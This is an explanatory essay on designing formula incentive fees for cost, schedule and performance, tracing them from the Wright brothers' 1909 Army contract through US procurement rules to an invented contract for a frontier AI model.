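# Designing formula incentive fees for cost, schedule and technical performance, and writing safety into them for frontier AI contracts

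## What a formula incentive fee is and when a buyer can use one

A formula incentive fee raises or lowers a contractor's profit according to a calculation that the buyer and contractor agree on before work starts. The calculation is usually based on the job's cost, the delivery date and the product's performance. The US Department of Defense and NASA have long used such fees for development work, where neither side can estimate the cost with much confidence. Hildebrandt (2010), in *Performance, Award Fee and Cost Incentives during System Design and Development*, traces the practice to the contract for the US Army's first aeroplane.

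In December 1907 the Army's chief signal officer, James Allen, advertised for a flying machine in *Signal Corps Specification No. 486*. The target speed was 40 mph, and the price depended on the speed the machine reached in a trial. The price rose 10 per cent for each mile per hour above the target, up to 44 mph, and fell 10 per cent for each one below it, down to 37 mph. At 36 mph the price dropped to half, and below that the Army would reject the machine. The Wright brothers' price for 40 mph was $25,000, so each 10 per cent step was worth $2,500.

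Orville Wright flew the speed trial on 30 July 1909, five miles out to a hill in Alexandria, Virginia, and five miles back. The Army's timekeepers recorded 37.735 mph on the way out and 47.431 mph on the way back, an average of 42.583 mph (Bradsher, 2019, *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909*). The Army paid $30,000, which was the target price plus $5,000 for the two full miles per hour above the target speed, with nothing for the remaining fraction.

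The scale showed the Wrights that the Army was willing to spend $2,500 for one more mile per hour, which Hildebrandt calls an implicit statement of value. The brothers had a reason to add the extra mile per hour only if it would cost them less than $2,500. The Army could set this incentive without anyone in the Signal Corps knowing how to make an aeroplane faster.

The specification called for an average of the time over the course, but 42.583 mph is the simple average of the two speeds. Dividing total distance by total time gives about 42.03 mph. Both figures fall on the 42 mph step, so the payment was the same either way, but on a slightly slower flight $2,500 would have depended on the meaning of "average". The brothers also chose their passenger with the bonus in mind. Lieutenant Benjamin Foulois had never been up in an aeroplane, and later learned that they had picked him because he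 was short, light and good with a map. The choice was fair, and it is typical of sellers under a formula, who work on the test as well as on the product.

Orville thought the machine could reach 45 mph in better conditions, which would have doubled the bonus to $10,000, and the specification allowed three trials. When asked about another flight, he said the brothers had met the requirements and would stop there. Bradsher gives no reason, but the danger may have been one. During the September 1908 trials, a propeller had cracked and the machine had crashed, killing Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge and putting Orville in hospital for seven weeks.

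The Army made safety a pass-or-fail requirement and put no price on it. The machine had to stay up for an hour under perfect control, return to its starting point and land without any damage that would stop it from taking off again at once. Extra speed could not make up for a bad landing. The contract therefore set minimum requirements that the machine had to meet before the Army would accept it, and a separate speed target that affected the price.

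### From cost-plus-fixed-fee to firm-fixed-price

The Wrights bore all the cost of building and testing their aeroplane, and the Army owed them nothing until it accepted the machine. Hildebrandt describes the deal as in effect a firm-fixed-price contract with a bonus for airspeed. Such a deal works when the seller can estimate the cost of the job and can survive being wrong. A new missile or a frontier AI model may meet neither condition. A contractor who has to name one price for work that nobody has done before will probably add a large margin for whatever might go wrong. Without that margin, the contractor may run short of money halfway through, which is bad for the buyer too.

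Under the opposite arrangement, a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the buyer repays all allowable costs (those its rules accept as proper charges) and adds a fee that stays the same whatever the job costs. This lets a contractor take on very uncertain work. But it gives the contractor no financial reason to control costs, except that overspending might lose it the next contract.

Formula fees fall between the two. They leave the contractor with part of the cost risk, ideally enough to make saving money worthwhile but not so much that the contractor refuses the job or pads the price.

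| Contract type | What the buyer pays | What an extra dollar of cost does to the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | Allowable costs plus a fixed fee | Nothing |
| Cost-plus-incentive-fee | Allowable costs plus a fee that moves with cost between a minimum and a maximum | Takes an agreed fraction of a dollar off the fee, until the fee reaches its minimum |
| Fixed-price incentive | Cost plus a profit that moves with cost, under a ceiling price | Takes an agreed fraction of a dollar off the profit and, past a certain point, the whole dollar |
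| Firm-fixed-price | One agreed price | Takes the whole dollar off the profit |

Either of the middle two becomes a multiple-incentive contract when its formula also pays for delivery date or technical results.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the rulebook for most US government purchasing, and its Part 16 covers contract types. The revised Part 16, which the government publishes online under the heading *FAR Overhaul*, matches each type to what the buyer knows. A firm-fixed-price contract suits work with clear specifications and a price the buyer can judge to be fair at the outset. Cost reimbursement is for work that the buyer cannot define, or whose cost nobody can estimate, well enough for any kind of fixed-price contract. It is illegal to set the fee as a percentage of cost, which would let the contractor earn more by spending more.

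The big American shift towards formulas came in the early 1960s. The Air Force was developing missiles in a hurry and at first used many cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought these wasteful and argued that each dollar moved from cost-plus-fixed-fee to a fixed-price incentive contract would save 10 cents. According to Hildebrandt, cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts fell from 39 per cent of military procurement dollars in 1960 to 14 per cent in 1964. The Defense Department's 1962 guide to incentive contracting recommended including performance in the formula alongside cost.

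A formula needs more groundwork than a fixed fee. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, the targets must be realistic and achievable, and the fee varies only with performance against them, so a contractor gets no bonus for merely meeting the minimum requirements. For a fixed-price incentive contract, the contractor also needs an accounting system that can support the final cost figure, and both sides need enough cost information at the start to set a sensible target. A senior contracting official must sign a finding that the incentive serves the government's interest. No contract may reward speed or performance without also including an incentive or constraint on cost, because the buyer could otherwise pay more for an improvement than it is worth.

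The requirement for good cost information is hard to apply to frontier AI. Formula fees suit cases where the buyer and lab can estimate a plausible cost but expect the actual cost to differ. If they knew what a training run should cost, the buyer could come close to fixing a price. If they have no idea, the target cost is a guess, and the lab will gain or lose fee depending on how accurate the guess was.

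### Formula fees and award fees

An award fee is an incentive fee that the buyer decides by judgement after the contractor has performed, rather than by formula. The buyer writes a plan in advance of what it will assess. At intervals a board of officials reviews the contractor's work and recommends an amount, and a designated official decides. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, this decision belongs to the government alone. A contractor whose overall cost, schedule and technical performance is below satisfactory gets no award fee, and the government may not carry unearned fee over to a later period to give the contractor a second chance to earn it.

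With a formula incentive fee, the contractor can work out the fee for any result before spending a dollar, and can plan its work around the formula. This helps the buyer if the formula measures what the buyer wants, but a buyer who picks the wrong measure will pay for the wrong thing and has no right to change the measure later. An award fee depends on the buyer's judgement, so it can account for things nobody foresaw, but the contractor has to trust that judgement and the buyer has to be willing to give a bad grade.

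In 2005 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, criticised the Defense Department for paying excessive award and incentive fees. High ratings were common, and some programmes let contractors try again for fees they had missed. Hildebrandt is fairly forgiving about the ratings and points out that high grades are also common in ordinary staff appraisals. In one study that used a five-point scale, about 77 per cent of employees got one of the top two grades and about 2 per cent got one of the bottom two. The department responded with a series of memoranda between 2006 and 2008 that told its buyers to use objective criteria wherever they could.

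The current rule likewise reserves award fees for work too complex or uncertain for objective targets set in advance, and it requires the buyer to show that the benefit justifies the extra effort of monitoring. Much of what a buyer would want to know about the safety of an AI model seems too complex or uncertain for such targets, at least for now.

A contract can also use both. The Navy's development contract for the F/A-18E/F fighter in the 1990s combined a cost share, formula payments for measurable performance and award fees. Hildebrandt thinks this combination has considerable merit, because a buyer can often observe aspects of a contractor's conduct that could not have been written into a formula.

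### The US rules in late 2026

The American rules on when an agency may use a formula fee changed in 2026. Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), signed on 30 April, makes fixed-price contracts the default. The stated reason is that cost reimbursement gives contractors little incentive to control costs. The order cites a review that found about $120 billion in cost-reimbursement contracts for consulting alone in fiscal year 2024.

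An agency can still use other contract types, but a contracting officer has to justify the choice in writing, and for large contracts the head of the agency has to approve it. The revised Part 16 sets the threshold for that approval at $100m for the Department of Defense, $35m for NASA, $25m for the Department of Homeland Security and $10m for all other agencies. The head of the agency may delegate the approval only to the agency's chief acquisition officer or to another senior official outside the career civil service.

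The exemption that matters most for frontier AI is the one for research and development. The order and the regulation differ on its scope. The order waives only the agency head's approval, so the contracting officer must apparently still submit a written justification. The *FAR Overhaul* text waives the special justification altogether for research and development contracts, leaving only the ordinary duty to record in the file why the agency chose the contract type.

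A second way to avoid the approval is to use a fixed-price contract whose incentives depend only on factors other than cost. It counts as a fixed-price contract and needs no special justification. The Wright contract would qualify today. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16* (2026) and National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) both predict that agencies will use more contracts of this kind.

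The approval rule is less clear for a fixed-price incentive contract that also shares cost. The revised Part 16 describes every fixed-price incentive contract as a fixed-price contract, which should exempt it from the rule. But it expressly exempts only those with incentives "based solely on factors other than cost". This suggests that the rest do need approval, so a cautious agency would get the approval signed.

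A US agency's options also depend on what it is buying. For commercial products and services, the revised Part 16 generally requires a firm price, or a fixed price with adjustments for costs such as wages and materials, and it forbids cost reimbursement. So an agency that buys access to a model already on the market could not normally put a cost-sharing formula in the contract. An agency that commissions a new model, with a training run that would not otherwise happen, has a much stronger case that it is buying research and development. It could then use any of the types in the table.

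These rules are in force through "class deviations", which are standing permissions to depart from the codified FAR, the version in the Code of Federal Regulations. The codified FAR changes only through formal rulemaking with public comment. In the meantime, the FAR Council, the group of agencies that maintains the regulation, has posted model text online, and each agency adopts it by issuing a class deviation. *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) directs agencies to update their deviations for Part 16 by 15 July 2026 and encourages them to keep the deviations in effect until the FAR itself changes.

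The codified Part 16 has no such strong preference for fixed prices. It generally allows a negotiated contract to be of any type or combination of types that promotes the government's interest, according to National Law Review. The FAR Council proposed a permanent rewrite of Part 16 on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The proposal gave no date for a final rule. Until one takes effect, agencies follow their deviations, and the Code of Federal Regulations keeps the older text.

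These American purchasing rules would not bind an international project, whose members would write their own. But some parts, such as the ban on percentage-of-cost fees and the separation of minimum requirements from targets, look worth borrowing whatever one thinks of the preference for fixed prices.

### A joint AI project and an invented contract

The buyer here is a public or international project that hires private laboratories to develop frontier AI models. Each lab keeps its own staff, management and shareholders, and probably its other customers, while the project supplies money and decides what it wants built. The project does not employ the labs' engineers, so it can get them to slow down or run another round of tests only through its rights under the contract or through the fee. Each lab also has its own reasons to care about speed and capability, since a lead over its competitors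 may be worth more than anything the project pays. A formula that rewards speed and capability therefore strengthens incentives the lab already has.

The following contract and all its figures are invented. A project hires a lab to train and deliver one frontier model. They agree on a target cost and a ratio for sharing any difference between that and the actual cost. They also agree on a target fee, which the lab earns if it hits the target cost exactly and no other bonus or penalty applies. Finally, they set a delivery date and choose an index for scoring the model's capability.

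| Term | Figure |
|---|---|
| Target cost | $2,000m |
| Target fee | $160m |
| Share ratio, project first | 70/30 |
| Worth to the project of each month of early delivery | $50m |
| Worth to the project of each point on the capability index | $20m |

The target fee is 8 per cent of the target cost. If the job costs $2,000m and nothing else changes the fee, the project pays a total of $2,160m. Under the share ratio, the lab gains 30 cents for each dollar it saves and loses 30 cents for each dollar it overspends, within the contract's limits. With a minimum and maximum fee, this would be a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract. With a ceiling price, it would be a fixed-price incentive contract.

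The last two rows show what the project would gain from an earlier or more capable model, which is the most it should give up to get one. A month is worth as much to the project as two and a half index points. These values are not bonuses. The bonus that would lead the lab to make the same trade is a different amount, because the lab bears only 30 cents of each extra dollar it spends on going faster. The Army could use one figure for both the value and the bonus because the Wrights paid for every improvement themselves.

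The table has no row for safety. The Army's price scale had none either, but its acceptance tests covered safety, because an officer on the field could see whether the machine had landed intact. A project taking delivery of a frontier model has no comparably simple test of safety.

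## Setting the target cost, the share ratio and the limit on price or fee

The cost part of a formula fee needs four numbers: a target cost, a target fee, a share ratio and a limit on the fee or the price. With s standing for the contractor's share, the formula is:

fee = target fee + s × (target cost − actual cost)

In the invented contract, s is 0.30. If the lab finishes the job for $1,900m, it earns $190m, which is the $160m target fee plus 30 per cent of the $100m it saved. If it spends $2,100m, it earns $130m.

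An all-or-nothing bonus does not reward each dollar saved, and the Department of Defense's *Guidance on Using Incentive and Other Contract Types* (2016) warns against it. If a buyer offers $1m for finishing at or below a certain cost, the buyer does best when the contractor exceeds that cost by one dollar. A contractor that can no longer meet the figure has no reason to save anything.

### The range of costs and the target

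Before choosing a target, the buyer needs a range of likely costs. *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16* (2026), from the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), advises buyers to build this range by listing what could go wrong and estimating the probability and cost of each item. The list should include technical trouble and delays because they usually add cost. But the buyer should not assume the worst case throughout, since a sensible contractor rearranges its work during a delay instead of leaving its whole workforce idle. For the invented contract, suppose the project and the lab agree that the cost will almost certainly fall between $1,600m and $2,400m.

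The Pentagon has two answers on where in the range to put the target cost. For fixed-price incentive contracts, the Department of War's 2026 text starts from a cost that the contractor is as likely to exceed as to beat. The Department of Defense's 2016 guidance puts the target near the optimistic end, at a figure it calls "reasonably challenging, but achievable". The contractor should be able to reach it through efficient management, without exceptional performance. An arbitrarily low figure would only damage the buyer's credibility. The 2026 text also directs buyers to follow the 2016 guidance, so both answers are current.

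The choice matters less than it seems, because the fee depends on the target cost and the target fee together. The Department of Defense gives the example of three offers with the same 70/30 share and the same $130m ceiling price:

| Target cost | Target profit | Profit as a share of target cost |
|---|---|---|
| $94m | $13.8m | 14.7% |
| $100m | $12.0m | 12.0% |
| $112m | $8.4m | 7.5% |

All three pay the contractor the same at every final cost. Likewise, raising the lab's target cost from $2,000m to $2,200m and cutting its target fee from $160m to $100m would not change what it is paid, as long as the limits stayed the same in dollars. Negotiators who argue only about the target cost, or about the fee as a percentage of it, may be arguing over figures that make no difference to the payment.

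All this assumes that the cost range is realistic. *Defense Procurement Outcomes in the Incentive Contract Environment* (Belden, 1969) cites a study of twelve weapon systems by Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer, in which the error in predicted development cost averaged 220 per cent of the initial target. An overrun of that size would take the invented contract to $6,400m. No share ratio works well with an estimate that bad, and the two sides would do better to use a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract for the early work and set a target afterwards.

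### A different share on each side of the target

The share ratio can differ for savings and overruns. Belden mentions a First World War shipbuilding contract that split savings 50/50 and left overruns unshared. If the target is in the middle of the range, the Department of Defense recommends the same ratio for both, which is why the invented contract uses 70/30 for savings and overruns alike. If the target is near the low end, the contractor will probably overrun, so the department recommends giving it a large share of any savings and a small share of any overrun. A target near the high end calls for the reverse, such as giving the contractor 20% of savings and 70% of overruns.

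In the department's example of an opening offer, the target cost is $100m and the target profit is $15m. The contractor keeps 80 cents of each dollar saved below the target cost and bears 20 cents of each dollar spent above it. If the final cost is $90m, the contractor's profit rises to $23m.

This arrangement gives the contractor a weaker incentive than it appears to. With an optimistic target, the final cost will probably be above $100m, where the contractor keeps only 20 cents of each dollar it saves. It keeps 80 cents only if the cost falls below $100m, which the buyer itself thinks unlikely. The arrangement may help to get a tight target signed, but a buyer who wants steady pressure on costs should look at the share that applies at the likely final cost.

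### Limits on the fee and on the price

A cost-plus-incentive-fee contract limits the fee, while a fixed-price incentive contract limits the price. Belden compares them on a job with a target cost of $100,000, a target fee of $10,000 and a 60/40 share ratio.

In the cost-plus version, the fee cannot go below $2,000 or above $18,000, which is $8,000 either side of the target fee. The fee changes by 40 cents for each dollar of cost, so it reaches a limit when the cost is $20,000 above or below target. The two sides therefore share costs between $80,000 and $120,000. Outside that range, the contractor in effect has a fixed fee.

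The fixed-price version has a ceiling price of $120,000 and no minimum or maximum profit. Adding the cost to the profit formula gives the price the buyer pays below the ceiling:

price = target price + buyer's share × (actual cost − target cost)

The target price is the target cost plus the target profit, here $110,000. To find the cost at which the price reaches the ceiling, set the price equal to the ceiling and solve for actual cost. The answer is the point of total assumption:

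point of total assumption = target cost + (ceiling price − target price) ÷ buyer's share

For Belden's job this is $100,000 + $10,000 ÷ 0.60, or $116,667. The contractor still earns $3,333 at that cost, but each further dollar of cost reduces its profit by a dollar. Its profit is zero at $120,000, and above that it loses money.

The two versions pay the same between $80,000 and $116,667. At a cost of $75,000, the buyer pays $93,000 under the cost-plus contract and $95,000 under the fixed-price one, because no maximum holds the profit down. At $125,000, the buyer pays $127,000 under the cost-plus contract. Under the fixed-price contract it pays the $120,000 ceiling and the contractor loses $5,000. (Belden gives the last price as $125,000, which cannot be right with a $120,000 ceiling.)

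In the invented contract, the minimum fee of $40m and the maximum of $280m are each $120m from the target fee. Dividing $120m by the contractor's share of 0.30 gives $400m either side of the target cost, so sharing runs from $1,600m to $2,400m, the whole of the likely range. If a ceiling price of $2,400m replaced the fee limits, the point of total assumption would be $2,000m + ($2,400m − $2,160m) ÷ 0.70, or about $2,343m.

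| Actual cost | Lab's fee, cost-plus-incentive-fee | Lab's profit, fixed-price incentive |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500m | $280m | $310m |
| $1,600m | $280m | $280m |
| $2,000m | $160m | $160m |
| $2,300m | $70m | $70m |
| $2,400m | $40m | $0 |
| $2,600m | $40m | −$200m |

A sharing range can be too wide as well as too narrow. Suppose the project kept the minimum fee at $40m and the maximum at $280m but stretched the sharing range to run from $1,000m to $3,000m. The lab's share would have to fall from 30 to 12 per cent. Saving $100m would then earn the lab $12m instead of $30m, and most of the difference between the minimum and maximum fee would depend on costs that nobody expects. The project would probably cost more as a result.

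A range that is too narrow also raises cost. With fee limits of $130m and $190m, sharing would stop below $1,900m and above $2,100m, so a lab that had spent $2,100m would lose no further fee by spending more. The Department of Defense therefore wants the formula to work over the full range of reasonably foreseeable costs. It adds that a high maximum fee should come with a low minimum, which may be zero or, in rare cases, negative. Each limit must be a dollar amount, because the ban on percentage-of-cost fees also applies to the limits.

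To set a ceiling price, the department starts with the risks that the target cost leaves out. In its example, a contractor with a target cost of $100,000 and a target profit of $13,000 faces $6,000 of such risks. The buyer decides how much profit the contractor should still earn if all of them occur. If the buyer chooses $10,000, the contractor loses $3,000 of profit on a $6,000 overrun, so its share is 50 per cent. The ceiling is the $106,000 cost plus the $10,000 profit, or $116,000. If the contractor has less control over the risks, the buyer might settle on a profit of $11,500. The contractor's share then falls to 25 per cent and the ceiling rises to $117,500.

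By this method, the $2,400m price ceiling in the invented contract is a little low. The lab would bear every dollar of cost above $2,343m, and both sides thought costs could reach $2,400m. A price ceiling of $2,440m would keep the 70/30 share in effect up to that cost.

The cost-plus version looks like the better fit for a new frontier model. The Department of War advises against a fixed-price incentive contract when the cost risk is too great to set a realistic ceiling, and it prefers cost reimbursement for developing major defence systems. A ceiling also protects the buyer only while the contractor keeps working, and the 2016 guidance states that contractors will not simply accept large losses.

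### How large a share

Economists have two main reasons for sharing cost, and each leads to its own formula for s. The simpler one treats cost sharing as insurance. Hildebrandt gives the share that divides the risk best between two cautious parties:

s = τC ÷ (τG + τC)

Here τC is the contractor's risk tolerance and τG is the government's. Risk tolerance is a dollar measure of how large a gamble a party is willing to take. A company with a tolerance of $100m would just about accept a coin toss that won it $100m or lost it $50m. A 30 per cent share is right for the contractor if its tolerance is three-sevenths of the government's. If the government's tolerance is nine times the contractor's, the contractor's share should be only 10 per cent.

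The formula depends on strong assumptions. Both parties' attitudes to a gamble must stay the same however rich they are (economists call this exponential utility), and they must be equally uncertain about the cost when they sign. After signing, the contractor must learn the true cost of each option before making any decision, and care only about its accounting profit on this contract. Under these assumptions, the best share does not depend on how uncertain the cost is, which Hildebrandt admits is contrary to most people's expectations. The share also has no effect on what the contractor does, which removes buyers' main reason for sharing cost.

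The other reason is effort that the buyer cannot see. A lab could save money by moving its best engineers from its own products to the project, but it cannot bill the project for what those products lose. It will move them only if each dollar saved on the project costs it less than s dollars elsewhere. With a 30 per cent share, the lab would not give up 40 cents of its own business to save the project a dollar, even though the lab and the buyer together would be 60 cents better off. A larger share would encourage such moves, but caution about risk is a reason to keep the share small.

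Hildebrandt points to a textbook model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1992) that combines the two. In its simplest form the buyer does not mind risk, and the best share is:

s = 1 ÷ (1 + V ÷ (τC × K))

V is the variance in cost (the square of the standard deviation) caused by things outside the contractor's control. K is the amount the contractor would save if it kept every dollar of the savings. As an invented example, suppose the standard deviation is $250m, the lab's risk tolerance is also $250m, and K is $100m. Then V is 62,500, dividing it by 25,000 (the risk tolerance times K) gives 2.5, and the best share is 1 ÷ 3.5, or about 29 per cent. If the standard deviation doubles to $500m, the best share drops to about 9 per cent.

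No buyer knows these quantities well enough to calculate a share to the nearest percentage point. Hildebrandt quotes the economist William Rogerson, who wrote in 1995 that the best contract "varies tremendously" with details the government may be unsure about, and that the theory has been valuable mainly for clarifying the incentives. The buyer can still use the direction of each effect. The lab's share should be larger when the lab has many ways to save that the buyer can't see and plenty of money to absorb a loss, and smaller when the cost depends largely on luck.

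If the lab's share is too small, the lab may ignore it. Under a 95/5 share, saving $20m earns the lab $1m, which may not be worth its senior managers' time. Costs then rise, and the project pays 95 per cent of the increase. If the lab's share is too large, the lab will ask for a higher target fee to cover its risk, and it will have more to gain from cutting work that the contract does not measure, including safety work. For a first development contract, the Department of War suggests that fairly small fee adjustments for cost may be appropriate, with larger ones for performance.

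### Padded targets and menus of contracts

A lab that has trained similar models probably knows more about the cost than the project does, and it gains by exaggerating that cost. If it gets the target cost raised by $200m and the target fee stays at $160m, its fee rises by $60m at every cost where the formula applies. It does no extra work for this money, and its incentive to save the next dollar is unchanged. If the ceiling price is 120 per cent of the target cost, the ceiling also rises by $240m, which moves risk back to the project.

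A target that is $200m too low costs the lab $60m in the same way. The lab may refuse the job, or it may sign and hope to recover the money through changes to the contract.

A contractor gains more from padding the target cost as its share of savings rises. Under a 40/60 share, the same $200m would be worth $120m to the lab. So a buyer who raises the contractor's share to encourage saving also gives it more reason to inflate the target.

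Records of past costs are one defence. For production programmes where the contractor must certify its cost data, the Department of War requires buyers to obtain the actual costs of earlier contracts for the same or nearly the same item. A project could ask for the accounts of the lab's previous training runs, although a run at a new scale may not closely resemble the last one.

The buyer can also discourage a padded target by attaching less generous terms to it. The Department of Defense distinguishes between a contractor that produces new facts and one that refuses to budge. In its example, new facts justify raising the target cost from $100m to $105m on the same generous terms, with a 15 per cent profit. If the buyer then goes up to $108m just to get a deal, the profit falls to 13.19 per cent, the share becomes 50/50 for both overruns and underruns, and the ceiling stays at $127m. Compared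 with the $105m target, the contractor earns the same if the job costs $105m, but about $1.5m less if it costs either $100m or $110m.

*Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, 1986) extends this idea by letting the contractor choose from a menu of contracts. It assumes that the buyer can see the final cost but not how efficient the contractor is or how hard it tries. In the model, the buyer's best menu runs from a fixed price, under which the contractor keeps everything it saves, to contracts under which it keeps progressively smaller shares of the savings. Efficient contractors choose a large share because they expect to beat the target.

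A two-item menu for the invented contract shows how this works. Suppose the lab knows whether the job will cost $1,800m or $2,200m but the project does not, and that the lab will accept any expected fee of at least $100m.

| Contract | Fee if the job costs $1,800m | Fee if the job costs $2,200m |
|---|---|---|
| Single contract: target $2,000m, fee $160m, share 70/30 | $220m | $100m |
| Menu option A: target $1,800m, fee $160m, share 40/60 | $160m | −$80m |
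| Menu option B: target $2,200m, fee $100m, share 90/10 | $140m | $100m |

A low-cost lab chooses option A and a high-cost lab chooses option B, so neither gains by misstating its cost. The project pays the low-cost lab $60m less than under the single contract, and that lab now keeps 60 cents of each further dollar it saves. The drawback is that a high-cost lab keeps only 10 cents and will not try very hard to save. The project has to accept this because, if option B had a larger share, a low-cost lab could earn more by choosing it, and the project would have to make option A more generous.

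Long menus of contracts are hard to explain and negotiate. *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation* (Rogerson, 2003) examines how much a buyer would lose by offering just two options, a fixed price and full cost reimbursement. If all the supplier's possible costs are equally likely and each further saving gets harder at a steady rate, this simple menu always captures at least three-quarters of the gain from the best possible menu. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from offering any sensible choice.

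The Department of Defense describes a similar choice, though it doesn't call it a menu. In one negotiation, the buyer offered either its own lower target cost with a 50/50 share, or the contractor's higher target with less profit and an 80/20 share. The buyer suspected that the higher target was padded, and the 80/20 share would return most of the likely savings to the government. A contractor that believed it could meet the lower target would have earned more by accepting that target.

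Menus have a weakness when the parties expect to deal again. A lab that picks option A reveals that its costs are low, and the project may use that in the next negotiation. If the lab expects this, it may choose option B and give up $20m now to protect a better target later. Each option would also need its own schedule and capability bonuses, because the right bonus depends on the lab's share of cost.

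### The Pentagon's 50/50 share and 120 per cent ceiling

The standard starting point for fixed-price incentive contracts in American defence buying is a 50/50 share ratio and a ceiling price of 120 per cent of the target cost. The Department of Defense's *Increase the Use of Fixed-Price Incentive (Firm Target) Contracts* (2011) proposed these figures as "the default arrangement". In the final rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplements*, the department softened this to "the point of departure" to make clear that buyers must judge each contract on its own facts.

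Since 16 March 2026, Pentagon buyers have used replacement text for the DFARS, the defence supplement to the FAR. The Department of War removed the 50/50 share and the 120 per cent ceiling from the regulation but kept them in the non-binding guidance that goes with it. The codified rule, DFARS *216.403-1 Fixed-price incentive (firm target) contracts* (2026), still had the old wording in May 2026.

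The figures were meant for work moving from development into production, when most of the technical risk has gone. The 50/50 share assumes that the contractor is equally likely to beat or miss the target cost, and the ceiling assumes that it can very probably finish within 120 per cent of that target. Neither assumption is safe for a new frontier model.

A 50/50 share and a ceiling price of 120 per cent of the target cost also fit badly with a low target fee. In the invented contract, the ceiling would be $2,400m, but the point of total assumption would be higher, at $2,000m + $240m ÷ 0.50, or $2,480m. The lab's profit would fall to zero at a cost of $2,320m, and the project would share the lab's losses over the next $160m of cost. The Department of Defense takes a point of total assumption above the ceiling as a sign that the buyer should check the calculation or rethink the terms. With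 that share and ceiling, it happens whenever the target profit is below 10 per cent of the target cost.

### When compute prices dominate the cost

Much of the cost of a frontier model is likely to be compute, the chips and data centres that train it, and the price may be hard to forecast. Suppose the lab plans to use 700 million chip-hours at $2 each, for $1,400m of the $2,000m target cost. If the price rises by a quarter to $2.50, the lab overruns by $350m and loses $105m of fee. If the price falls by a quarter, it gains $105m. The fee would then depend mostly on luck. The Department of War advises against using only cost incentives in contracts for advanced development work when events outside the contractor's control may decide whether it meets the cost target.

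One remedy is to remove the effect of price changes from the cost before sharing it. Fixed-price contracts can include an economic price adjustment, which pays the contractor more or less as an agreed price index moves. If the contract also shares costs, the Department of War requires the buyer to subtract the adjustment payments from the contractor's allowable costs before applying the share. The department wants the adjustment to follow a spending plan fixed in advance, regardless of what the contractor buys.

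The second rule matters if, for example, the price rises to $2.50 and the lab finds a way to train the model with 600 million chip-hours. The lab spends $1,500m on compute and $600m on everything else, or $2,100m in total. Without an adjustment, it has overrun by $100m and loses $30m of fee, despite using a seventh less compute than planned. The adjustment is 50 cents for each of the 700 million planned chip-hours, or $350m. Subtracting it leaves $1,750m, so the lab gains 30 per cent of $250m, or $75m. That $250m is what the 100 million unused chip-hours would have cost at the new price. An adjustment based on actual chip-hours would credit the lab with only the old price of $2 for each one saved. A cost-plus contract can make the same subtraction when it calculates the fee, with no separate payment, because the project already reimburses the lab's costs.

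Finding an index may be harder. The Department of War wants an index broad enough that no single company, including the contractor, can move it, but not so broad that irrelevant prices affect it. A few large firms sell much of the world's AI computing, and some of them develop models or own stakes in labs that do. The revised American rules are also stricter about price adjustments than the old ones. According to National Law Review, a contracting officer must now find the adjustment necessary, for example to protect both sides from large swings in labour or material costs. It is unclear whether rented computing counts as a material.

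The lab could instead buy its compute in advance at a fixed price. This removes most of the price risk, but the project should then lower the ceiling. The Department of War gives the example of a contract in which fixed-price subcontracts make up half the target cost. A 120 per cent ceiling then gives the contractor protection equal to about 40 per cent of the cost still at risk, which is probably too much. If the lab fixed the price of all $1,400m of compute, only $600m would still be uncertain, and a $2,400m ceiling would let that part overrun by two-thirds.

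If the main uncertainty is how much compute the model will need, the two sides can set the target in stages. Under a fixed-price incentive contract with successive targets, they agree on an initial target cost and profit, a ceiling price, and the point at which they will negotiate a firm target. The Department of Defense allows this only if reliable cost information will arrive early in the work. Smaller training runs before the main one might supply it, but the lab could get a higher firm target by making those runs look expensive. The department's rules partly guard against this with a formula, agreed at the start, that lowers the firm target profit as the firm target cost rises. The formula normally lowers profit less steeply than the final cost share would, so the project would still need to check the early runs closely.

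The project could also buy the compute and supply it to the lab. The price risk would then stay with the project, which can probably bear it more easily. But if the lab got the compute for free, it would have no financial reason to use less. The contract should therefore charge each chip-hour to the lab's account at an agreed price and include that charge in the cost the two sides share.

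## Pricing early delivery and technical results, and checking the combined formula

If the fee depends only on cost, a lab can earn more by training a weaker model. Minimum requirements limit this but give the lab no reason to exceed them. A buyer who wants more can add bonuses and penalties for the delivery date and technical results. The buyer has to set their size according to the lab's share of cost, because the lab will weigh the bonus against the fee it loses through extra spending.

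### The right size for a bonus

Hildebrandt gives the example of a weapon whose reliability could rise from 0.96 to 0.98. The improvement is worth $10m to the buyer, and the contractor's share of cost is 0.30. Spending $10m on the improvement would reduce the contractor's fee by $3m, so a $3m bonus would leave it even. If the contractor can do the work for $9m, its fee falls by $2.7m before the $3m bonus, so it makes the improvement. If the work would cost $12m, its fee would fall by $3.6m before the bonus, so it leaves the reliability at 0.96. The buyer would also prefer that, since the improvement would cost $2m more than it is worth.

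In general, the contractor gains from an improvement when the bonus is larger than s times its cost. The buyer wants the improvement whenever its value is larger than its cost. These two tests approve the same improvements only if:

bonus = s × value to the buyer

The contractor's fee then changes by s × (value − cost), and the buyer keeps the rest. At a cost of $9m, the improvement is worth $1m more than it costs, of which the contractor gets $0.3m and the buyer $0.7m. (Hildebrandt gives the buyer's gain as the full $1m, which leaves out the change in fee.)

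The rule works even if the buyer doesn't know what an improvement would cost. The contractor may learn the cost only halfway through the job, and the same bonus will lead it to the right choice whether that cost is $9m or $12m. But the buyer must know how much it values the improvement, and be able to measure the result and audit the final cost.

In the invented contract, a month is worth $50m to the project and a point on the capability index is worth $20m. With a share of 0.30, the bonuses should be $15m a month and $6m a point. If delays and shortfalls cost the project the same amounts, the whole formula is:

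fee = $160m + 0.30 × ($2,000m − actual cost) + $15m × months early + $6m × points above target

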